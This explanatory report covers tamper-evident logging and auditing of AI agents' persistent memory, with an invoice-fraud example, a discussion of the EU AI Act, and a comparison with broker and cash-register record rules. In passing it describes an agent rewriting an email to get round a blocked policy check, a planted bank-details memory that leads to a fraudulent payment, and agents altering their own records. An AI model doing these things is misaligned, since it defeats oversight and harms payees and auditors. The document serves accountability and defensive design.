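| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Earlier attempts, refusals and approvals |
| Policy checkability | Can the record show whether the action complied? | A field for each fact the policy depends on |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The chain from the clerk's request through the agent to the payment tool |
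| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Protection against later changes |

Suppose company policy requires a phone call before the agent uses new bank details. If the log has no field for the call, the auditor can't decide whether the payment complied, however many events the log contains. Nian and colleagues prove the general result for rules that software can check. The result follows almost directly from the definitions, but it means that poorly chosen fields in January can leave auditors unable to check any payment that year.

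Missing context can also mislead auditors. In one example, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent rewrites the message and gets a person's approval. A log that shows only the final email would hide that the agent had been working around a refusal.

Their integrity scale has four levels: no protection, append-only, hash-chained and signed. They describe the top level as letting outsiders verify a record without relying on the original system. But a company that holds its own signing key can rewrite its log and sign it again, so a forged log could get the highest grade. The scale needs a fifth level for logs whose checkpoints are held by someone outside the company.

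Nian and colleagues also report 617 security findings in six prominent open-source projects, which suggests that many agent systems lack the basic security that a trustworthy log depends on. Checking each action before it ran and keeping a tamper-evident record added a median of only 8.3 milliseconds, so delay is a weak reason to omit these measures.

An investigator may also need to know what people decided about the agent. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a tamper-evident trail that records approvals, waivers and the reasons for them alongside technical changes. In one of its scenarios, a customer follows a bank chatbot's advice and applies for an unsuitable mortgage. The bank has to find out which model version and prompt template were in use and who approved them. In many current systems, that information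 is scattered across configuration files, software logs and email threads. At the invoice company, such a trail could show who switched on automatic merging of memories, or who loosened the payment gate in May.

### Five claims about the bank-details note

Suppose the company sends a checkpoint of its memory log to an outside witness every evening, and its model provider keeps copies of the agent's traffic. An auditor could then test five claims that matter in the dispute with the supplier.

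| Claim | What would support it | What would contradict it | What stays undecidable |
|---|---|---|---|
| This memory existed on 3 March | The note's text, with an inclusion proof for that evening's checkpoint | Every entry under that checkpoint, with the note not among them | Whether an unlogged copy existed earlier |
| It was not edited | A match between the logged text and the text in the agent's prompts | A prompt in which the text differs | Changes that someone reversed before the agent next read the note |
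| It came from this email | The mail server's copy, and the provider's copy of the exchange in which the model read the email and wrote the note | A checkpoint from before the email arrived that already covers the note | Whether the email was honest |
| It caused the payment | Replays of the exact prompt with and without the note | A complete prompt that didn't contain the note | Why the model trusted the note |
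| Nothing was deleted | Consistency proofs for logged entries, and an independent record of every other write | An old prompt with a retrieved memory that the log never lists | The loss of memories that no outsider's record covers |

**Existence.** One good record can support the claim that the note existed on 3 March, but refuting it takes a complete set of records. The reverse is true in the email case. Auditors can date the note only as precisely as the checkpoints allow. If the first checkpoint to cover it dates from 9 June, they cannot tell whether it existed on 3 March.

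The claim about editing needs rewording before anyone can test it, because the memory service merged the note with another in April and the parties could disagree about whether that was an edit. A better version would be "The account number that the agent read on 9 June is the one it saved on 3 March." Auditors can settle this by comparing the logged note with the provider's copy of the June prompt. The comparison can't show whether anyone changed the number in between, since an employee could have changed it in May and changed it back the next day.

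To check a claim about the note's source, the auditor needs either the provider's copy of the exchange or the company's text and a hash of it that the provider kept. The note's own lineage record is not enough, because the company can sign a new version. Without either form of evidence, the auditor can neither confirm nor refute the claim.

A log alone can't establish what caused an agent's action. Wang and colleagues point out that different runs can leave the same record of which evidence supported which conclusion, so an auditor can't reconstruct how the agent ran from that record. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) likewise finds that current traces are poor evidence of what caused an action. The auditor has to replay the step, and should fix the decision rule first. For example, the parties could agree on 20 runs with the note and 20 without, and on how large a difference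 in results would count. A replay of several steps also needs the original harness, because the harness controls what the model sees next. The same paper cites a comparison in which harnesses running the same model differed by up to a factor of 40 in tokens (pieces of text) used per solved task.

"Nothing was deleted" is the hardest of the five claims to support. Consistency proofs cover only what was in the log when an outsider received a checkpoint. The provider's copies cover notes the model wrote, but an employee could type a note into the memory store and later remove it without the provider seeing either change. Unless an independent record also covers the staff console, auditors can't determine whether anything was deleted, and the company should claim only that nothing covered by the proofs or the provider's copies was.

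### What an auditor needs besides the records

Other parties hold much of this evidence, so the auditor may need the consent of the model provider, the mail host and the bank, or a court order. Zhao advises customers to ask, before they buy an agent, whether they or an auditor they appoint can obtain each record.

The auditor also needs verification software that the company didn't write, the public keys, the dates when each key was valid, and the names of the people who could use the matching secret keys. If entries are salted or encrypted, the company has to hand over the salts or decryption keys as well.

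Reading the results takes skill, and there may be too many for people to read unaided. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) proposes an AI assistant for auditing trading agents. Ordinary software would extract the evidence from records the assistant can't change. The assistant would sort the evidence and draft findings, and a person would check the cited records before signing off. This check is essential because people tend to trust automated summaries too readily.

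Auditor independence is harder to arrange. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, is funded by donations and accepts no funding from AI companies or from employees of the leading ones. However, it discloses that it uses large amounts of free model access from the companies it assesses. An accounting firm that the invoice company chooses and pays would have a more direct conflict of interest.

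### What AI companies now show outsiders

AI developers gave outside evaluators considerably more access in 2026. These evaluators study models and safety practices, not customers' memory logs, but the terms of their access show what outsiders can negotiate.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. In October, Anthropic brought six METR employees into its offices and gave them company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto the employees' reports but can require some redactions.

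METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and state whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know that something is missing and roughly what, much as they would from a tombstone in a log, but they have to take METR's word for what it showed.

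Outsiders given access can also reach a different conclusion from the company's. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The verdict was only "plausible" partly because such claims are hard to state precisely. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, worries that talk of "auditing" has got ahead of the science. Claims about memory are easier to state precisely because a company can specify which entries and dates it means.

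OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements in November with the assessors Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. A Transluce team has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

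OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms fall short of the promise. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls it essential that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. An auditor of agent memory should insist on the same right, since a "supported" verdict means little to readers who don't know which records the auditor was refused.

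Apollo argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) that many risks depend on the procedures and controls around a model, such as whether a company's monitors cover every place the model runs. An auditor of the invoice company would likewise have to inspect the installation to check that no second agent bypasses the recorder.

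## What current rules require, in AI and in other fields

Many companies keep few records beyond those the law requires, which limits what auditors can check. The EU AI Act will require some operators to keep agents' logs, but it doesn't require them to make later changes to those logs detectable. American stockbrokers and Austrian and German shopkeepers already work under stricter record-keeping rules.

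### The logging duties in the EU AI Act

The Act separates providers, who develop an AI system and put it on the market or into service under their own name, from deployers, who use one in their work. The invoice company is a deployer if it bought its agent, and both a provider and a deployer if it built the agent for itself.

Three provisions deal with logs. They apply only to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that depends mainly on what a system is for.

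| Provision | Who must comply | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically |
| Article 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Article 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |

The European Commission's *Article 12* page gives the first of these in full, and it is short. High-risk systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to three purposes:

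- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone has substantially modified it
- the provider's monitoring of the system after it goes on the market
- the deployer's monitoring of the system in use

Article 12 lists minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out faces in a crowd. The logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. There is no such list for an agent that screens job applicants.

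The text of Article 19 on artificialintelligenceact.eu and the European Commission's *Article 26* page both call for logs to be kept for a period appropriate to the system's purpose. The usual minimum is six months, though other laws, especially on data protection, can change it. If these duties applied to the invoice company, and six months were appropriate, it could delete its log of the March email on 3 September. The log could then be gone before a supplier discovered the missing payment in its year-end accounts. Both duties apply only to logs under the company's own control, so they may not cover a copy kept by a separate memory service.

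None of the three provisions mentions memory, the sources of stored information, hashes or signatures. Recital 133, part of the Act's explanatory introduction (also on artificialintelligenceact.eu), lists cryptographic methods among the ways to prove where AI-generated content came from, which shows that the legislators knew of such methods, although they did not require them for logs.

A regulator could still argue that the Act covers memory by implication. Article 12 calls for traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system", and *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) reproduces recital 71, under which records should make it possible to trace a system and verify its compliance. If a recruitment agent rejects an applicant because of a note it saved about her last year, a log without that note would hardly make the decision traceable. A provider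 could reply that Article 12 concerns the functioning of the system as a whole, and that its logs show the system working as designed. Neither reading would require hash chains. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that the Act "prescribes outcomes", such as traceability, and leaves the architecture to the provider.

*Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that the Act doesn't specify a log of an agent's session either, and that keeping a log doesn't satisfy the separate duty of human oversight in Article 14. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that Article 14 is the better legal basis for demanding useful records. A bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty but lack the fields, or the links between them, that an overseer needs to answer the question that matters. This reading is sensible, and it would support requiring lineage more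 readily than requiring tamper-evidence.

The Act's other protections for records are indirect. Article 15 requires cybersecurity measures against attacks such as poisoned training data. A regulator might extend this requirement to poisoned memories, but the measures are aimed at attacks by outsiders. A company that gives authorities false information risks a fine under Article 99, so a manager who handed over a rewritten log would break the law, but the Act provides no way to detect the change.

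*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is more optimistic, describing regulators and standards bodies as converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. The AI Act supports this for automatic recording and arguably, in part, for completeness. For tamper-evidence, the support comes mostly from drafts and voluntary guidance.

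### Which agents the Act covers

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that agents are not a separate legal category. The rules for AI systems apply to them, and the logging duties follow only if an agent counts as high-risk. There are two ways to qualify:

- **Annex I:** the agent is a safety component of a regulated product, or is itself such a product, and the product needs a third-party assessment. Medical devices are an example.
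- **Annex III:** the agent has one of the listed uses in eight sensitive areas, including employment, education, essential services and law enforcement. Some systems in these areas are exempt because they pose no significant risk.

Paying suppliers' invoices is not a listed use, so the agent in the invoice case would probably fall outside the logging duties. When the EU was preparing the Act, an estimated 85% of AI systems would have faced no requirements under it, according to the European Commission.

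Whether the logging duties apply to an agent could depend on how its provider advertises it. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system that its provider presents as suitable for almost any task counts as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the sales material suggests otherwise. A general office assistant could therefore come under the logging duties while a specialised payment agent, which handles more money, does not. A deployer who turns a general assistant into a recruitment tool can also take on the provider's duties.

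Splitting an agent into parts wouldn't avoid the rules. Freshfields explains that the draft guidelines assess connected systems as a whole, including agents that coordinate with one another, and exempt only genuinely separable parts that do procedural or preparatory work. A memory service that gives a recruitment agent notes on applicants would be hard to fit within that exemption.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means. According to the document, its public consultation ran until 23 July 2026.

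### When the duties begin

The logging duties were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for Annex I products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Its stated reasons are that technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready, and that keeping the original dates would have raised companies' costs. The regulation did not change Articles 12, 19 or 26.

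If a provider put an agent on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only once someone significantly changes its design. This exemption also covers later copies of the same agent. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not significantly changed. Agents change often, so whether the duties apply to an older agent will often depend on whether a new language model or memory system counts as a significant change of design.

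The amending regulation names "Agentic AI" in a list of codes for the bodies that certify AI systems. More usefully, it requires the Commission to write guidelines on Article 26 as well as Article 12, which was already covered. The Commission could use those guidelines to explain, without any new law, what the logs of an agent with persistent memory should contain.

### Logging standards in draft

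Most companies will look to technical standards for the details of the EU AI Act's requirements. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers.

Two logging standards are in preparation. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, reached its final-draft stage in spring 2026 and that the European one, prEN 18229-1, went out for comment. The international standard supplies the technical detail, and the European one adapts it to the AI Act. The catalogue entry for the European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, gives 28 May 2026 as the start of the enquiry and 30 May 2027 as the planned publication date, six months before the first logging duties apply.

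ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025) is the earlier version of the international standard, on which national bodies voted between November 2025 and February 2026. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), by the German electrical engineering association, summarises it clause by clause. A system should log routine operation, the results of automated checks, and interventions by people. For an error, the log should include the failed operation, any retries and how the system recovered. The operator decides who may read, write and delete logs, and stores them securely. These records help diagnose faults, but VDE's summary describes only access controls and backups, with no hash chains or outside checkpoints, so the operator's administrators could still rewrite the log.

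Some definitions in the European draft come closer to covering agent memory. The draft defines an event as any change of state, including an expected change that did not happen, such as a confirmation call that nobody made. Logs can also record changes to stored data and its quality, which could include an update to a memory entry.

Its idea of traceability is narrower. An authority or provider should be able to use the logs to verify that the system was operating as the version originally approved, and within its intended purpose. The accounts-payable agent could pass that test on 9 June while paying a thief, because its intended purpose was to read stored notes and pay invoices.

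The draft also ties how long logs must be kept to the possible harm. If a harm would be irreversible, the provider must ensure that logs last until someone can identify and attribute it, which would often mean more than six months. But "harm" means injury to health or interference with fundamental rights, and a loss of property counts only if it can lead to one of those. The supplier's missing money would probably not qualify.

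The draft deals with log protection, life-cycle coverage and privacy in a single clause of less than a page. It takes its definition of integrity, "accuracy and completeness", from another standard. Integrity in this sense is more than a hash chain provides.

### Internet-Drafts and voluntary guidance

The most direct demand for tamper-evidence comes from Internet engineers. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) explains how existing identity standards can show which agent is acting and with whose permission. Its six authors work for companies including Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and Okta. By September 2026, an IETF working group had adopted the document and replaced it with a group draft known as AIMS. Its section on audits includes the sentence "Audit records MUST be tamper-evident", as quoted by Zhao.

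Zhao explains that a capitalized "MUST" in an Internet-Draft is a requirement for software that implements the draft and creates no legal duty. Nobody has to implement the draft. It also lapses after six months unless someone updates or replaces it, and under its standard notice it should be cited only as work in progress. Kasselman and colleagues intended the July version to become an informational document, which has a lower status than a standard. A regulator or a customer could still make the draft's requirement binding by writing it into a rule or a contract.

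Even a company that followed AIMS could fail to record the account number in dispute in the June payment. Zhao points out that AIMS's seven minimum fields include the action an agent requested but not the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email or the account number for a payment.

In another draft, *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) propose that the user, the agent and each outside service record their own part in an action and link the records with a shared identifier. A separate auditing service stores the records, for much the same reason that Dai and colleagues added a second writer. Kuehlewind and Birkholz observe that a typical log contains "payment executed" without linking the payment to anyone's intention or approval. Like Emirdag's profile, their design focuses on actions.

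Another Internet-Draft on the IETF website does cover memory. It describes a system, already in use at one registry, that logs hashes of an agent's stored state so that the agent's later sessions and outsiders can detect tampering. The draft has no more legal force than the others.

Guidance from other organisations is voluntary too, and most of it concerns actions:

- **OWASP,** a nonprofit that publishes software security advice, includes memory poisoning among its ten main risks for agents. *Agentic process evidence* quotes its verification standard, which asks for logs of security-critical actions with the approver, the time, the details of the action and the outcome.
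- **NIST,** the US standards institute, released a draft on documenting AI in 2026. Zhao notes that it covers datasets and models and leaves whole systems to future work, so an agent's memory is outside it.
- **Singapore's** Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI includes traceability and auditability, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*.

American financial regulators instead apply their existing rules to AI. PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026) reports on a panel of lawyers, compliance executives and technology suppliers. They said that neither the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) nor FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, had set retention rules specifically for AI, but that existing duties generally apply whether a person or an AI system does the work. A compliance software company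 with products to sell assembled the panel, but FINRA takes a similar position in its own notices. The existing duties are also much stricter than the AI Act's.

### Stockbrokers' records in the United States

SEC Rule 17a-4 governs how broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, keep records such as trade ledgers, order tickets and business communications. Firms must keep some of these records for three years and others for six.

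From 1997, a firm that stored these records electronically had to use write-once storage, which nobody can erase or overwrite. Everyday business systems don't work that way, so many firms ran a second system just to satisfy the rule. In October 2022, the SEC added an alternative. A firm may now keep its records in an ordinary, editable system if it also keeps a complete audit trail with the following:

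- every change to a record and every deletion
- the date and time of each creation, change and deletion
- the identity of the person responsible, where there is one
- whatever else is needed to show that the record is authentic and to re-create the original

Of the existing rules, this one comes closest to requiring a change history for agent memory. If it applied to the invoice company, the manager could edit the March note, but the company would have to be able to produce the original wording. Blanking out an old version, as Anthropic's platform allows, would break the rule unless the company had kept a copy elsewhere.

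The rule does not, however, require cryptography. The firm does not have to send hashes to anyone outside it, and the firm or its storage supplier runs the system that writes the audit trail. A dishonest administrator with enough access could rewrite both the record and its history. The SEC relies on inspections and penalties instead. Its examiners and FINRA's can demand the records and the audit trail in a usable electronic form, and someone must promise to give regulators access if the firm refuses. That person had to be an outsider before the amendment but can now be one of the firm's senior executives. The amendment made compliance more convenient and gave the firm more control over its own evidence.

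The penalties give some idea of how the rule has worked. In December 2016, FINRA fined twelve firms a total of $14.4 million for keeping records in a form that they could alter. In September 2022, the SEC announced penalties of more than $1.1 billion against sixteen Wall Street firms that had failed to keep text messages in which staff discussed business on their personal phones. Write-once storage had protected everything that reached it, but these messages were never stored there. Neither set of fines shows how much tampering the rule prevented, because undetected tampering would not appear in the figures.

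It isn't clear how the rule applies to a broker's AI agent. The firm must keep its business communications, which include internal memoranda about its business. An agent's note to itself resembles a memorandum in some ways, but it has no human author or reader, and software may merge it with another note the next day.

### Signed cash registers in Austria and Germany

A shopkeeper who pays tax on sales has a reason to delete some sales from the till, and for years software was available that did this without leaving a trace. Austria and Germany responded by requiring tills to digitally sign their records.

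Austria's rule took effect in April 2017 and uses a hash chain much like the one in the invoice example:

1. The shop obtains a signing device, such as a chip card, from an approved supplier. It registers the device and the till with the tax office.
2. For each cash sale, a category that includes card payments, the till assembles the receipt number, the time, the amounts at each tax rate and an encrypted running total of all sales. It adds a value computed from the previous receipt.
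3. The device signs this data. The till stores the result in its log and prints it on the receipt, usually as a QR code.
4. An inspector scans a receipt, verifies the signature and looks for the same sale in the log.

The secret signing key stays in the device, where the shopkeeper can use it but can't copy it. The tax office also receives the key that decrypts the running total, so inspectors can check that the log is complete. If a receipt from noon has a total of €48,200 and one from the evening has €49,100, the log must contain €900 in sales between the two. If it contains only €700, then €200 in sales is missing.

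Each receipt is also a small checkpoint, because it depends on the one before it and the customer takes it out of the shop. The shop must submit one receipt a year to the tax office for checking, so the authorities receive at least one checkpoint even if no inspector visits.

Since 2020, Germany has required electronic tills to have a security device certified by the Federal Office for Information Security. The device numbers each transaction when it begins and, when it ends, signs a record of the start and end times, the type of transaction and the method of payment. A transaction that the cashier abandons also leaves a record, which would be a good feature in an agent's log too. Inspectors may arrive unannounced during business hours and export the log through a standard interface.

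| | US broker-dealers | Austrian tills | German tills |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the business records | Trades, orders, communications and other business records | Each cash sale | Each transaction, from its start |
| Who controls the signing key | The rule requires no key | The shop can use it but not copy it | The shop can use it but not copy it |
| What outsiders hold | Nothing, unless the firm chooses an outside party | Customers' receipts and one receipt a year | Customers' receipts |
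| How inspectors check | They request records and the audit trail | They compare receipts with the log | They visit and export the log |

The devices can't detect a sale that nobody enters. When the German rule began, a shop could also avoid it by using an open cash drawer with no electronic till. Both countries made receipts compulsory so that a customer, or an inspector posing as one, might notice a missing receipt.

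Signed tills were expensive to introduce. The German government estimated in its 2016 bill that businesses would spend a one-time €470 million or so, plus €106 million a year. Austria paid shops a €200 subsidy for a new or converted till.

The effect on tax fraud is harder to establish. Austria's government had forecast roughly €900 million a year in extra revenue from the new tills. The OECD reported in 2017 that value added tax revenue rose by 15% in the affected sectors after Hungary introduced tills that report directly to the tax office. But prices, consumer spending and other measures against fraud also affect revenue, and Hungary's tills send the authorities far more data than Austria's or Germany's. The increase suggests that compulsory records can change behaviour, but it doesn't show how much signatures contribute.

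### Why a memory is harder to record than a sale

The tax rules show that governments can require hash chains and protected keys from very small businesses. If a café can run a signed log, so can an operator of AI agents, though deciding what to log is harder.

An agent's memory has no natural unit comparable to a sale, which has a beginning, an end and a price. Lawmakers could list a sale's fields in a few lines, and cashiers know when one has taken place. The accounts-payable agent saved a note in March, and the memory service merged it with another in April. A regulator might count two events or three, depending on whether the merged note is a new memory or a change to the old ones. Under the European draft, any change of state can be an event, so there could be thousands a day, and the provider would have to decide which were relevant.

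Sales and trades also involve a second party. A customer knows the price and takes away a receipt, and the buyer and seller in a trade each have their own records. An agent's memory usually has no second party with its own record, although the model provider may have a copy of the original note.

The running total on an Austrian receipt works because sales are amounts of money, so a missing €200 sale leaves a €200 gap. An inspector can also compare the sales log with the cash in the drawer and the stock on the shelves. An agent's memories cannot be added up, and inspectors have no independent measure of how much an agent should remember.

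Finally, *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that decisions are spread across several agents, so no single log captures a whole decision, and an investigator has to assemble the evidence from several places.

Business messages are a better comparison for agent memory than sales. They have no fixed content, many have no clear beginning or end, and nobody can calculate how many there should be. The SEC requires brokers to keep all business communications, so they don't have to decide which sentences in a conversation were important. In practice, firms capture everything that passes through approved channels and forbid staff to use others. This approach fails when people use another channel anyway, as the fines of 2022 show. An agent might do the same by keeping bank details in a spreadsheet.

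## How a requirement could be written and what it would cost

A regulator who wants agents' memory to be checkable could choose among at least five duties. The operator could have to:

- keep ordinary logs
- link its log in a hash chain that it holds itself
- give checkpoints of the log to an outsider
- arrange a second writer for consequential actions
- record the full lineage of every memory entry

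Each duty protects against different people.

| Duty | An outsider plants a false memory | The operator rewrites its records | The agent alters its own records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logs | Helps staff reconstruct the attack | No protection | Protects only if the agent can't write to the logs |
| Operator's own hash chain | Same as ordinary logs | Exposes careless edits | Exposes careless edits |
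| Outside checkpoints | Same as ordinary logs | Exposes any change to entries under a checkpoint | Exposes the same changes |
| Second writer | Shows what the agent read before it acted | Exposes omissions and inventions, if an outsider keeps the second record | Exposes omissions and inventions |
| Full lineage | Can stop the harmful action, if a gate reads the lineage | No protection alone, since the operator can sign new lineage | Shows what the agent derived from what, if the agent can't write the lineage |

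Ordinary logs are enough when everyone is honest and something has broken. The invoice company's staff could use them to trace the payment to the note, but the supplier's lawyer would have to trust the company about the result.

A hash chain kept by the operator protects against tampering less than it seems to. In *Halo-record*, Zorz (2026) describes a free program by Brian Kuan that writes an agent's actions to a hash-chained file, which customers can check without the vendor's permission. But Zorz explains that an operator could delete the records of one bad day and recompute the chain.

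One objection is that the requirement could give false assurance. Dai and colleagues argue that a seal computed by the party that writes a record does not make the record true. Zhao lists "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof" among six common operator claims. To support even part of that claim, an auditor needs a checkpoint held by another party and a record that the agent doesn't write. No evidence can show that a log is tamper-proof. The objection is right about a chain on its own. A rule could answer much of it by requiring operators who say a log has been verified to state who holds the checkpoints and which events an independent record covers.

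External checkpoints would reveal that someone had recomputed the chain, but they would not reveal events that nobody logged. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from the goals of their recorder.

Such omissions can be exposed only if a second party also writes records. If the dispute is with the operator, that party has to be someone like the model provider or the bank.

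Of the five duties, only full lineage could help stop the payment on 9 June. Without checkpoints, it protects the company from the thief, but the supplier would still need protection from the company.

### Which agents and memories to cover

The broadest rule would cover every agent with persistent memory. Zhang's proposed right to a complete record would be at least as broad for agents' actions. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* proposes creating a hash-chained record each time information passes from one part of an agent system to another, including every write to memory. A law requiring these records would apply to a home assistant that remembers its owner's recipes.

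A rule could instead cover only high-stakes uses, as the AI Act does. But a list of uses misses agents like the one at the invoice company, whose task sounds routine. Emirdag's "material action" test suits agents better because it depends on what an action does, such as moving money or changing someone's rights, rather than on the product's label.

The narrowest rule, which sounds proportionate, would cover only memories that justify a consequential action. It can't determine when to start recording, because nobody knows on 3 March that the bank-details note will lead to a payment. If recording starts on 9 June, the history that investigators want won't exist.

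A workable compromise is to cover the whole memory of any agent that can take a material action, and to reserve the expensive duties for the action itself. Such a rule might read:

1. The operator records each creation, change and deletion of a memory entry, with the entry's sources.
2. At least once a day, and before any payment above a set amount, it sends a checkpoint to a party it does not control.
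3. For each material action, it keeps the exact prompt and ensures that someone outside its control keeps a record of the same event.
4. It reports any gap in these records within a fixed number of days of discovering it.
5. It may erase the content of an entry if it leaves a tombstone.

The objection about surveillance grows stronger as the requirement's scope widens. Spain's data protection authority has warned that detailed logs can turn into "hyper-surveillance" of the people who use an agent. To address this, Zhang proposes leaving the record with the user. Zhang argues that the AI Act's logging rule assumes a central provider, while someone who runs an agent at home is provider, deployer and overseer at once.

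That answer works well for personal agents, whose owners are mainly protecting themselves from the software. It doesn't help a clerk whose employer owns the machine, or a supplier whose money is missing. In those cases, the operator can keep the text while an outsider holds only hashes, and the law can limit how managers use the logs. People who run agents only for their own affairs could reasonably be exempt.

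### Who would hold the checkpoints

Anyone outside the operator's control could hold them. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest choosing a holder to suit the dispute. Write-once storage is enough for a company's internal audit. Two businesses that already know each other can agree on a public log or a timestamp authority. A public blockchain makes sense when the parties haven't agreed on anyone to trust.

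The invoice company and its supplier could name a witness in their contract. The company can't appoint itself. Emirdag states that the guarantees are void if one organisation is both operator and custodian.

Some people object that such a rule would make everyone depend on custodians. Bindschaedler and colleagues raise a version of this objection in their case for blockchains. The rule would also benefit firms that sell witness or custody services, because customers would be legally required to buy them. Kuan plans to fund halo-record with a paid witness service, and Emirdag's employer offers custody.

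A custodian can also become a point of failure. Emirdag allows either the operator or the custodian to number the records. The operator can prepare records without waiting if it numbers them itself, but if the custodian numbers them, every record has to wait for a reply, and an outage at the custodian could stop the company from paying anyone.

Sending small checkpoints to several witnesses avoids most of this. If one witness is offline, the others still have the hash, and the agent can keep working. A blockchain also reduces dependence on any one firm, but it doesn't preserve the evidence. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that if the company loses the text of its log, the published hash proves only that a log existed.

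### When a check fails or a record is missing

A record fails under Emirdag's rules if its signature or either of its hashes doesn't verify, or if its number isn't exactly one higher than the previous record's.

A regulator also needs to know why a check failed, because faults can look like tampering. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that programs writing to one log at the same time lost records even though nobody was attacking it. The loss was about 10% with two writers and 31% with eight, until the developers added a lock that made the writers take turns.

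A crash can lose records without causing a failed check. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested Oathpost, a program Shaw built that approves or refuses an agent's tool calls. In one experiment, Shaw let the database confirm records before saving them to disk, then crashed it. Over five runs, the records of seven decisions that Oathpost had already issued disappeared, and every chain still verified because the loss only shortened it. An outside checkpoint taken just before the crash would have revealed the loss, but not whether a fault or a cover-up caused it.

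Penalties should therefore depend on what the operator could control.

| Event | Sensible consequence |
|---|---|
| A retrieved memory entry fails its check | The software withholds the entry and alerts staff |
| The software can't write a record | It refuses consequential actions, and marks a gap for minor ones |
| The log contradicts an outside checkpoint | The operator must explain, and can't rely on the log for that period |
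| The operator reports a lost log promptly | A fine only if the loss was avoidable |
| A log disappears after a dispute begins | A court may presume that the log would have hurt the operator's case |

MemLineage already withholds entries that fail their checks. The choice between refusing an action and marking a gap matters more, because it determines whether the business can keep operating when the recorder fails. Shaw tested both settings while crashing the database, Oathpost itself or a data cache. Agents set to refuse unrecorded calls attempted 6,163 calls, of which the software refused 364 and let none run without a recorded approval. Agents set to continue made 5,647 calls, all of which ran, and 168 left a gap marker.

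Oathpost continues by default, so a regulator who wants consequential actions to stop has to require it. A recorded approval doesn't prove that the action took place. In Shaw's wider tests, Oathpost recorded 287 decisions for requests that never received an answer, which is another reason to ask the bank for its own record.

These penalties work only if someone runs the checks. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that operators could deposit money that anyone could claim by proving fraud. That would reward outsiders for checking, but it would do nothing about a payment the operator never recorded.

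### Processing time

The extra delay is small for most agents. The figures below come from different machines and tasks, so they show the rough scale but can't be used to rank the systems.

| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| AuditWeave adds an event to a hash chain | 0.022 ms |
| Agent Flight Recorder records an event with every layer switched on | 0.048 ms |
| MemLineage writes a signed memory entry | 0.21 ms |
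| MemLineage checks eight retrieved entries | 0.72 ms |
| PunkGo records an action | 0.7 to 1.3 ms |
| Janus checks and records a step before releasing its effect | 5.4 ms |
| Oathpost adds a record to its database | 15.6 ms |

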